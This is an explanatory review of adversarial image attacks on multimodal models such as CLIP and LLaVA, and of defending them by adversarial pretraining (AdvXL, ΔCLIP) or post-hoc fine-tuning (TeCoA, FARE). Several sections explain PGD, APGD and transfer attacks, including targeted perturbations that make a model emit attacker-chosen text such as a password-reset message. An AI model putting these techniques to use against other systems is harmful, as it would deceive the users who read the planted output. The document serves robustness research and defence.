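# Robust base models and post-hoc fine-tuning as defences of multimodal systems against adversarial attacks

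## How images are used to attack multimodal models, and when defences can be trained in

Multimodal models are AI systems that take in more than one kind of data, most often images and text, and reply in text. They caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. An attacker can change the pixels of a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, and make a model give a wrong answer or even an answer that the attacker wrote in advance. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

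The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which a developer generates attacked images during training and trains the model to answer correctly despite them. A developer can do this while creating the base model (a general-purpose pretrained model that others adapt or build into products) or later, by fine-tuning a finished model (training it a little further). The choice affects how well the model still handles ordinary images and who can afford the defence.

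Most of the evidence comes from attacks on images rather than text, and from open research models such as CLIP and LLaVA, whose weights anyone can download. Commercial products are harder to study from outside, but they can be attacked too. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) cites a successful attack on Google's Bard chatbot, which needed fairly large changes to the image.

### From pixels to text

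LLaVA is a convenient example because its design is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it in *Visual Instruction Tuning* by joining two existing models, CLIP's vision encoder and the language model Vicuna, with a small new projection layer. The vision encoder turns each small patch of an image into a list of numerical features, and the projection layer converts each list into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted patches alongside the user's question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

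Most robustness studies use the next version, LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The model takes images of 336 × 336 pixels and has a slightly larger projection layer. The design is still a research standard. For example, *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) runs its main experiments on the same parts, with a projection layer that turns 1,024 numbers per patch into 4,096.

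The language model receives the encoder's output rather than the pixels, so any change an attacker makes to the image must pass through the encoder first. This is why so much defensive work concentrates on the encoder.

CLIP itself consists of two encoders, one for images and one for captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet, using what is known as a contrastive objective. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every caption, giving N × N similarity scores. Training raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers those of the N² − N mismatched ones. For image i, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

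$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where s_ik is the cosine similarity between image i and caption k, and τ is a learned "temperature" that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss is low when the true caption scores well above all the others. CLIP's training computes the same quantity for each caption against all the images and averages the two. The batches were large, at 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about a billion comparisons.

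A model trained this way can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption is closest to the image by cosine similarity. This measure depends only on the direction of the feature vectors, not their length, but LLaVA uses both. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that a change to the encoder that doesn't affect zero-shot classification can therefore still disrupt a language model that uses the encoder's features.

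### The stages of training

A LLaVA-type model goes through several rounds of training, and different parts change in each. The data sizes below are for the original CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

| Stage | Parts that change | Data | Where adversarial training can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretraining | CLIP's image and text encoders | 400 million image–caption pairs | During pretraining (adversarial pretraining), or in a short extra round on the finished encoder (adversarial fine-tuning) |
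| Alignment with the language model | Projection layer | 558,000 image–caption pairs | Attacked images while the projection layer learns |
| Instruction tuning | Projection layer and language model | 665,000 examples of instructions and answers | Attacked images with correct answers (adversarial instruction tuning) |
| Safety tuning | Varies by developer | Varies; often harmful requests with refusals | Attacked images with safe answers |

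The standard LLaVA recipe ends with instruction tuning and does not include safety tuning, which developers add when they want a model to refuse harmful requests. The closest LLaVA variant to a safety-tuned model is LLaVA-RLHF, which *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes, but it was meant to reduce hallucination (describing things that are not in the picture) rather than harm.

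In the standard recipe, the vision encoder's weights stay frozen from the alignment stage onwards. As a defence, a developer can therefore fine-tune the encoder separately and swap it into a finished LLaVA without retraining anything else. The swap works only if the new encoder's features for ordinary images stay close to the old ones, because the projection layer and language model were trained on the old ones. Researchers sometimes depart from this recipe. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lets the encoder keep learning during adversarial instruction tuning, at one twentieth of the base learning rate.

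### What an attacker may change

Studies of adversarial examples usually use an ℓ∞ budget, ε, to limit the attacker by capping the change to each pixel value. For a perturbation δ added to an image x, this means ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any pixel value.

With a budget ε of 8/255, an attacker can change each colour value in a pixel by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 200 and blue at 4, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208, and blue from 0 to 12, since values can't go below 0. The budget is a fraction because software usually divides pixel values by 255 before processing them, so red becomes 0.471 and can move by 0.031 either way. An image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 such values, and the attacker can change all of them at once, each slightly and in whichever direction does the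 most damage.

Schlarmann and colleagues judge changes at 2/255 to be imperceptible, and think a user paying close attention could notice those at 4/255. Many studies also test at 8/255 or 16/255, where the changes are easier to see.

The ℓ∞ budget is a convention that leaves out other kinds of attack. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) altered only 7 of an image's 577 patches, about 1.2% of the picture, and produced captions of the attacker's choosing 94–96% of the time. A model's score under a 4/255 budget is a poor guide to how well it would resist such an attack.

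### Wrong answers and chosen answers

An untargeted attack aims only to spoil the answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular output. Both use the loss on which the model itself was trained. For an image x, a prompt p and a text y made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

$$L(\theta; x, p, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and y_{<t} for the tokens before token t. The sum is small when the model considers the text y likely. In an untargeted attack, y is a correct caption and the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that makes L as large as possible. In a targeted attack, y is the attacker's own sentence and the attacker makes L as small as possible.

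Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tried both on OpenFlamingo, an open model that combines CLIP's encoder with a different language model from LLaVA's. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores a generated caption by the runs of words it shares with human captions, giving more weight to distinctive wording. Scores start at zero and have no fixed maximum; good models exceed 100. As a baseline for bad captions, they shuffled 1,000 human captions among the images and got an average score of about 3. OpenFlamingo scored 84.0 on unaltered images from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. Under untargeted attack, its score fell to 9.6 at ε = 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255, which is worse than the shuffled captions.

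The usual measure of a targeted attack is its success rate, the share of attempts in which the model's output contains the attacker's exact sentence. When the target was "Please reset your password", the attack succeeded on about 52% of images at 1/255 and on all of them at 4/255. For a longer sentence about vaccine side effects, the rates were 4% and 84%.

These numbers depend heavily on how long the attacker keeps trying. On 100 COCO images at 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein varied the number of steps:

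| Attack steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

Someone who stopped at ten steps would have concluded that the model was safe from targeted attacks.

A low success rate can also mislead, since a model that ignores the image and writes something irrelevant will never produce the attacker's sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore report CIDEr alongside the success rate to check that the model still describes the picture. The scores for question answering and classification are simpler. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is the share that remain correct under a stated attack and budget.

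### Who attacks, and with what knowledge

Schlarmann and Hein studied attacks on an honest user who asks an assistant about an image that a malicious third party has put online. The budgets are small because the change has to go unnoticed. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and is trying to get harmful content out of the model, so the image can look strange.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss changes with a small change in each pixel. Any open model can be attacked this way, and most experiments assume white-box access. An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack, using an adversarial image computed on a similar model. Schlarmann and colleagues found that transfer attacks often work. Images computed on OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO from 115.5 to 25.5, and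 images computed on LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. The two systems have different language models and connecting layers but share CLIP's encoder, so keeping the rest of a system secret probably gives limited protection if its encoder is public.

An adaptive attacker knows what defence is in place and designs the attack around it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) added random noise to each image before an ordinary LLaVA processed it, which disrupted the attacker's perturbation and recovered much of the lost performance. The defence still helped when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged the attack over many noisy copies. It failed against fully adaptive attackers with white-box access, and Malik and colleagues recommend it only where the attacker cannot see what happens at inference time.

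### The attacks researchers use as tests

Researchers use the following attacks both to demonstrate weaknesses and to measure robustness. The basic one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, moves each value a small step in the direction that helps the attack, trims any change that exceeds the perturbation budget, and repeats. The one-step version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

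PGD works poorly with a badly chosen step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed this with APGD (Auto-PGD), which starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If it isn't, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The tester only has to choose the number of steps.

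Croce and Hein then built AutoAttack by combining two versions of APGD with two other kinds of attack. One looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the other searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. One classifier of small images kept 89% accuracy under one version of APGD but 0% under the other, which shows why the variety matters. Such a gap can appear when a model's gradients vanish, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13. They still present it as a minimum test rather than a final one.

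AutoAttack was designed for classifiers, so studies of captioning and question answering use a staged procedure that Malik and colleagues call APGD-Ensemble. It runs APGD against several correct captions or answers in turn, then, to save compute, repeats the attack at higher numerical precision only on images where the model has not yet failed. Robustness figures are hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. One LLaVA with an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, for example, averaged 39.0 CIDEr at 8/255 under a single APGD run but 13.0 under the ensemble.

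Small gaps in accuracy between papers also deserve little weight. These attacks are slow, so researchers typically run them on 500 images per dataset, and at that sample size an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Wang and colleagues warn that their random sample differs from the one used in earlier work.

### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

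$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

In this formula, x is a training image, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss of a model with weights θ. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation δ within the budget ε. The developer looks for weights that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the training data 𝒟 (the average is written 𝔼). If the worst-case perturbation of an image doesn't fool the model, no other permitted perturbation of that image can. In practice, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the resulting robustness isn't proven and researchers have to measure it.

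The inner problem also makes the method computationally intensive. Each PGD step runs the image forward through the model to get the loss, then backward to find how the loss depends on each pixel. Once the pixels change, that gradient is out of date, so the next step needs a new forward and backward pass. After the last step, one more pair of passes updates the weights. Training on a K-step attack therefore takes roughly K + 1 pairs of passes per batch, or about eleven for a ten-step attack, while ordinary training takes one. Training on one-step attacks takes less computation, but *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that plain FGSM training proved insufficient against PGD.

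Only the loss in the formula changes between stages of a multimodal model's training. With CLIP's contrastive loss, the attacker perturbs images until they match the wrong captions, and with the language model's loss, until the model predicts the wrong next word.

### During pretraining or afterwards

Defences differ mainly in whether adversarial training starts during the encoder's pretraining or only afterwards. Wang and colleagues call the later start "post-hoc". An encoder trained on attacked images throughout large-scale pretraining learns its features from those images. Post-hoc fine-tuning starts with features learned from clean images and has to make them robust, in a much shorter round of training, without degrading them. Adversarial instruction tuning is a post-hoc defence if the model has an ordinary encoder, but it extends an existing defence if the encoder was adversarially pretrained.

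The labels "robust base model" and "post-hoc fine-tuning" describe when an encoder was made robust, and which one applies can depend on who is using the encoder. Malik and colleagues took encoders that had already been adversarially fine-tuned and trained new LLaVA models on them, starting from the alignment stage. The encoders' makers added the defence after pretraining, but for the builder of the new LLaVA, the robust encoder is the base model. Some encoders have had both adversarial pretraining on web data and later adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

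## The case for training robustness into the base model

People who favour adversarial pretraining think a model should learn to resist attacks from the same broad range of images it learns everything else from. The usual alternative is to fine-tune the vision encoder of a pretrained CLIP model on attacked images from ImageNet. ImageNet has about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, whereas CLIP originally learned from 400 million captioned images of almost anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the short fine-tuning makes the encoder overfit, so that it gets better at resisting attacks on ImageNet-like pictures but worse at recognising other things.

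This plausibly happens because small changes to the pixels move an ordinary encoder's features a long way, so the encoder has to change substantially to become robust. The training loss only measures how the changes to the encoder affect images in the training set. For example, ImageNet's categories rarely separate one car model from another, so training on its labels does little to preserve the features that distinguish them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet became worse at naming car models.

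Training on web images and their captions should avoid much of this, because a far wider range of features helps to match pictures with text. But CLIP's training already takes a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training often adds five to ten times more. Most researchers have therefore started from a finished model. As late as July 2025, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) described the existing defences for vision-language models as adversarial fine-tuning of a pretrained CLIP. Adversarial pretraining became practical only when researchers found a way to do most of it with little computation.

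### AdvXL, the forerunner

That method came from AdvXL, a project on image classifiers that is now mainly of historical interest. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adversarial training improves with size as ordinary training does. Most earlier work used small models and datasets, and the largest previous adversarially trained models had about 200 million parameters. AdvXL went up to a billion parameters and used DataComp-1B, a public set of about 1.3 billion image–caption pairs.

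Web images come with captions but no category labels, so there is no fixed list of classes for a classifier to learn. Wang, Li and colleagues instead used the text encoder from an ordinary CLIP-type model to turn each caption into a feature vector, and trained the image encoder to match attacked images to the right captions. They kept the text encoder frozen, and its size made almost no difference to the results. After this web-scale stage, they gave the image encoder a shorter round of adversarial training on ImageNet.

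The largest model reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model. Its clean accuracy was also higher (83.9% versus 78.9%). Although it was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, it beat earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points under attacks that limit the overall size of the perturbation (ℓ2) and by about 13 points under attacks that limit the sum of the changes (ℓ1).

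AdvXL also offers some evidence on whether variety matters separately from the amount of training. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack. All the models are vision transformers (ViTs), the standard design for image encoders. In each model's name, the letter gives the size (B for base, L for large, H for huge) and the number is the patch width in pixels.

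| Model | Data added to ImageNet | Training samples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | None | 294 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million images, 19,000 categories) | 294 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 827 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million web pairs) | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

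Only the first two rows isolate the effect of variety, since they use the same model and number of training samples. Between them, clean accuracy rises by a small 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4 points. The larger gains in later rows come from more varied data and longer training together. Wang, Li and colleagues had found that longer training on ImageNet alone brought diminishing returns, so variety may matter mostly because it lets a model keep benefiting from more training.

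Adversarial training can still overfit when more images are added. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) scaled up adversarial training on ImageNet with synthetic images and found that oscillations in the loss led to overfitting, which they then had to counteract.

### Why small images and weak attacks come first

AdvXL and ΔCLIP both use small images and weak attacks for most of their training. An image of 112 × 112 pixels has a quarter as many patches for the encoder to process as one of 224 × 224. In adversarial training, this reduces the computation for every step of the attack as well as for the weight update.

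Large encoders can be trained mostly on small images with little loss of accuracy. Li, Wang and Xie (2023), in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training*, trained ordinary CLIP models on shrunken images, then finished each with a brief round at full size. Shrinking the images until the encoder received 17 tokens instead of 197 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 6.2 points for a small encoder but only 3.0 for a large one. A milder reduction, to 112 pixels, made training about four times as fast and lowered the large encoder's accuracy by 0.3 points.

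Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarial training, using the smaller ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Starting with 112-pixel images cut the computation by three quarters and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Without the short final stage on full-size images, robust accuracy was 39.3% rather than 52.5%.

They also varied the number of attack steps in the first stage while keeping three-step attacks in the second:

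| Attack steps in first stage | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

Using stronger attacks early in training doubled the computation without improving robustness, probably because an encoder at that stage is so easy to fool that it can learn plenty from a one-step attack. However, these experiments used a small model and a narrow dataset. Wang and colleagues used two-step attacks in ΔCLIP's first stage and didn't publish a similar comparison.

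### The ΔCLIP recipe

ΔCLIP applies this approach to a complete CLIP-type model, meant both for zero-shot classification and for use in systems such as LLaVA. Like AdvXL, it is trained on DataComp-1B, but it has no final round of training on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues first train a text encoder in the ordinary way, on unaltered data, and then freeze it. From that point each caption has a fixed position in the feature space, and the image encoder has to learn to place attacked images near the right captions. Its objective is

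$$\min_{\theta_I} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L_{\text{con}}(x+\delta,\, t)$$

where x is now a whole batch of images with captions t, δᵢ is the perturbation of image i, θ_I stands for the image encoder's weights and L_con is CLIP's contrastive loss.

A batch with two captions shows how an attack can raise the loss. Suppose an image of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with a caption about a boat, and the temperature τ is 0.01. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by τ gives 10, so the model assigns the right caption a probability of more than 99.99% and the loss is almost zero. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.24 and 0.27, the probability of the right caption falls to about 5% and the loss rises to about 3. Training on the attacked image therefore changes the encoder much more than training on the original, which has almost no effect. In a real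 batch, the attacker can push the image towards any of thousands of captions, which may describe things that ImageNet has no category for.

Freezing the text encoder simplifies training but leaves that encoder undefended. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can also shift CLIP's features by altering the text, and developed a separate adversarial fine-tuning method for text encoders. This gap matters for image search and image generators that use CLIP's text encoder, but not for LLaVA, which uses only CLIP's vision encoder.

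Web captions are often short or only loosely related to the picture, so Wang and colleagues mixed them one-to-one with synthetic captions. The synthetic captions come from *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024), which used a language model to write longer, more descriptive captions for DataComp-1B. The new captions received an average rating of 4.14 from GPT-4V, compared with 3.71 for the originals.

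Wang and colleagues also added a captioning loss from an earlier model, CoCa, so the model learns to write the caption word by word from the image as well as to pick the right caption from a batch. The model may need to recognise only one distinctive detail to pick the right caption, but it needs to recognise most of the details the caption mentions to write it. Wang and colleagues report that the loss improved both clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments, but give no figures.

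The training then runs in three stages:

| Stage | Image size | Patches per image | Attack | Budget | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2-step PGD | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 256 | 3-step PGD | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 576 | 4-step PGD | 8/255 | 128 million |

The first stage makes about four passes through DataComp-1B. The third stage increases the encoder's image size to match LLaVA-1.5's and doubles the budget.

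A rough estimate of the computation is the number of samples times the patches per image times the passes per sample (one for each attack step, plus one for the weight update). By this estimate, the first stage covers 89% of the samples with about half the total computation. Running all three stages at 336 pixels with four-step attacks would have taken around nine times that total.

### Accuracy on unaltered images

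Wang and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with two ordinary CLIP models, OpenAI's original and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction. They concluded that ΔCLIP matches or outperforms both on unaltered images. The comparison favours ΔCLIP because it uses the H/14 architecture, which is larger than the L/14 used by the other two.

An earlier paper from the same group offers a closer match. In *CLIPA-v2*, Li, Wang and Xie (2023) trained an ordinary H/14 model on DataComp-1B and finished training it at 336 pixels. The table compares all four in percentages, using the 336-pixel version of OpenAI's model.

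| Test | OpenAI CLIP L/14 | OpenCLIP L/14 | ΔCLIP H/14 | CLIPA-v2 H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 70.9 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) | 77.5 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 82.7 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 89.1 | 84.9 | 91.3 | 94.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0 | 59.6 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
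| ObjectNet (household objects at odd angles) | 71.7 | 59.9 | 63.3 | 77.4 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 58.0 | 59.7 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4 | 89.6 | 91.7 | – |
| FGVC (aircraft models) | 33.3 | 25.0 | 40.3 | – |
| CIFAR-100 (small images of everyday things) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.1 | – |
| Pets | 93.6 | 91.9 | 92.1 | – |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4 | 62.3 | 37.8 | – |

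ΔCLIP is better than OpenAI's CLIP at recognising sketches, cars and aircraft and at finding captions, but slightly worse on ImageNet. It does much worse on three other datasets. It trails by about 8 points on ObjectNet. On EuroSAT it scores 37.8%, while both ordinary models score about 62%. On ImageNet-A it scores 46.1%, while OpenAI's models score 70.8% at 224 pixels and 77.5% at 336.

Wang and colleagues attribute the ImageNet-A result partly to OpenAI's private training data, because models trained on it tend to do well on that test. OpenCLIP's score of 46.5% seems to support this explanation, but CLIPA-v2 is strong evidence against it, because it was trained on the same public dataset as ΔCLIP and scored 82.7%. Adversarial training is a more likely cause, since ImageNet-A consists of hard photographs and an encoder that has learned to ignore faint detail may lose cues it needs to classify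 them.

Wang and colleagues do not explain the drop on EuroSAT. It seems to come from adversarial training in general rather than from ΔCLIP's method, since the fine-tuned encoders they tested scored even lower.

CLIPA-v2 also beats ΔCLIP by 7 points on ImageNet and 14 on ObjectNet. Some of this gap may come from longer training, as CLIPA-v2 saw 12.8 billion samples in its first stage and ΔCLIP saw 5.12 billion. When Li and colleagues trained a similar model on five times as many samples, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 3.8 points. Longer training could therefore explain perhaps two or three of the 7 points on ImageNet, but hardly a 37-point gap on ImageNet-A.

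ΔCLIP matches CLIPA-v2 only at linking images with captions, where the synthetic captions and the captioning loss probably help. Its near-parity with OpenAI's CLIP therefore seems due in good part to a larger architecture and better data, which have made up for much of the performance lost to adversarial training. A developer who now uses OpenAI's CLIP could switch to ΔCLIP and lose little on most tasks, but one who could have used an ordinary model of the same size and generation would lose more by choosing ΔCLIP.

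The losses shrink further when the encoder is used in a LLaVA model. Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with ΔCLIP as its encoder and compared it with the standard version, which uses OpenAI's 336-pixel encoder. The ΔCLIP version scored slightly lower on all seven benchmarks of visual reasoning and hallucination, but the gap was less than two points on each of the six scored out of 100. On questions that require reading text in an image, for instance, it scored 45.1%, compared with 46.1% for the standard version.

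In return, the developer gets a model that still works under attack. Under attacks of size 4/255, OpenAI's CLIP scored zero on all 15 classification datasets that Wang and colleagues tested, using 1,000 images from each. ΔCLIP's accuracy was 60.0% on ImageNet and 88.0% on Stanford Cars, where it scored 91.7% on clean images. It did worst on ImageNet-A, at 21.6%, and on EuroSAT's satellite images, at 5.0%, the two datasets where it had also lost the most accuracy on clean images.

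### Released models and an outside test

Other researchers can check these results because the weights are public. UCSC-VLAA's repository for *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) has two AdvXL models, and ΔCLIP is available from Hugging Face's *delta clip h14 336* page under a licence that allows commercial use. A smaller ΔCLIP, an L/14 for 224-pixel images, is on Hugging Face's *delta clip l14 224* page. Interest looks modest so far, as the larger model's page showed 170 downloads in a month.

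A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, developed both AdvXL and ΔCLIP, the latter with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The papers describe research models and do not establish whether any large developer trains its commercial encoders this way.

Malik and colleagues, a separate group, tested adversarially pretrained encoders in June 2026. They trained a new LLaVA on each of several encoders, so their results allow a comparison of different kinds of adversarial training data. The table shows CIDEr captioning scores on COCO and accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. The attack is APGD-Ensemble at 8/255.

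| Encoder | Data for adversarial training | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | None | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9 | 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Web images with captions | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 17.8 |
| AdvXL-H | Web images with captions, then ImageNet | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 1.2 |

Malik and colleagues describe AdvXLCLIP-H as a version of AdvXL without the final round of training on ImageNet. If that is the only difference, the extra round halved the model's accuracy at reading text, a skill that ImageNet's labels hardly require, and also made it less robust on both tasks. These results would then be the best evidence for the data-diversity argument.

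The last row suggests that adversarial training from the start isn't enough. The ViT-B/16 was trained this way, but only on ImageNet, and it did worst of the three robust encoders on every measure. It is also a smaller model, which must explain some of the gap. But in a separate test, Malik and colleagues mapped the features of several encoders into CLIP's feature space and measured how well the encoders then classified attacked images from other datasets. Those trained only on ImageNet did poorly there too, including a larger one of a different design.

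### Narrow data or the wrong task

In these comparisons, adversarial training on ImageNet uses a narrower range of images than pretraining, and it often trains the encoder to sort images into fixed categories rather than match them with captions. The effects of these two differences are hard to separate because the web data have captions and ImageNet has labels.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) agrees that fine-tuning on a classification dataset weakens the encoder and limits how far its robustness transfers, but attributes this mainly to the departure from CLIP's pretraining process. It proposes making adversarial fine-tuning more like pretraining, while still starting from an already pretrained CLIP model.

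There is good evidence that ImageNet is a poor dataset for learning robustness, but it doesn't establish the strongest version of the case for robust base models, that a developer has to train on attacked images from the first step. Brief adversarial fine-tuning on varied, captioned images might avoid the same damage with far less compute. To settle the question, someone would need to briefly fine-tune a finished CLIP on adversarial versions of ΔCLIP's data, with the same losses, and compare it with ΔCLIP at equal model size. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues ran that comparison.

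## The case for adding robustness by fine-tuning

People who favour fine-tuning start from the models developers already have. Most open multimodal models reuse CLIP's vision encoder or a closely related one, and ordinary CLIP has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. Few developers could repeat CLIP's pretraining, let alone an adversarial version. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, call adversarial training from scratch impractical for multimodal models because of the computation and data it needs.

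FARE, a fine-tuning method from Schlarmann and colleagues, takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. CLIP was trained on 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, while FARE goes through ImageNet twice, or about 2.6 million images, with a ten-step attack on each.

A fine-tuned encoder can also replace the original in finished systems without retraining the rest, as long as its features for ordinary images stay close to the original's. One robust encoder could then protect many products. Developers of some newer models keep training the encoder along with the language model, so a ready-made replacement wouldn't fit, but Schlarmann and colleagues expect that these developers could still apply FARE at the end of training.

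The case for fine-tuning depends on how much of the original encoder adversarial training preserves. The methods below differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

### Matching attacked images to class labels

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, the starting point for most later methods, in 2022. It keeps CLIP's text encoder fixed and turns ImageNet's 1,000 class names into captions, as in zero-shot classification. It then trains the image encoder to match attacked images to the right captions. The loss is

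$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, \psi(t_y))\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, \psi(t_k))\big)}$$

where φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder, t_k is the caption for class k and y is the correct class.

Only the 1,000 captions appear in this loss, so fine-tuning can ruin the encoder's match with any other text. Schlarmann and colleagues saw this effect when they tested an encoder trained with TeCoA at 4/255. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 75.2%, slightly above ordinary CLIP's 74.9%. But on Stanford Cars it fell from 77.9% to 37.9%, and the average over 13 datasets other than ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 54.2%.

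PMG-AFT, from 2024, adds two terms that tie the new model's outputs to safer reference points. As *Finetune Like You Pretrain* implements it, the loss is

$$L_{\text{PMG-AFT}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,P_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,P_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here P_θ and P_θ₀ are the probabilities that the new model and the original CLIP, respectively, give to the class labels, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first KL term penalises differences between the new model's output and the original model's output on the same image. The second penalises differences between the new model's outputs on the attacked and clean images. In the same paper's tests on 14 datasets, adding these terms raised TeCoA's clean accuracy from 51.4% to 54.3% and its accuracy under AutoAttack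 at 1/255 from 32.2% to 33.9%. But the outputs are still probabilities over ImageNet's labels, so the encoder can still change in ways that don't affect those probabilities.

Adversarial prompt tuning also uses class labels, but it leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and trains only the prompts that accompany the class names. This makes it a lightweight way to adapt CLIP as a classifier. However, prompts for the text encoder can't protect LLaVA, which uses only CLIP's vision encoder.

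### Keeping attacked features near the originals

FARE does without labels and captions altogether. Schlarmann and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and train the new encoder to give an attacked image the features that φ₀ gives the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The attack looks for the perturbation that moves the features furthest from their original position, and the weight update brings them back.

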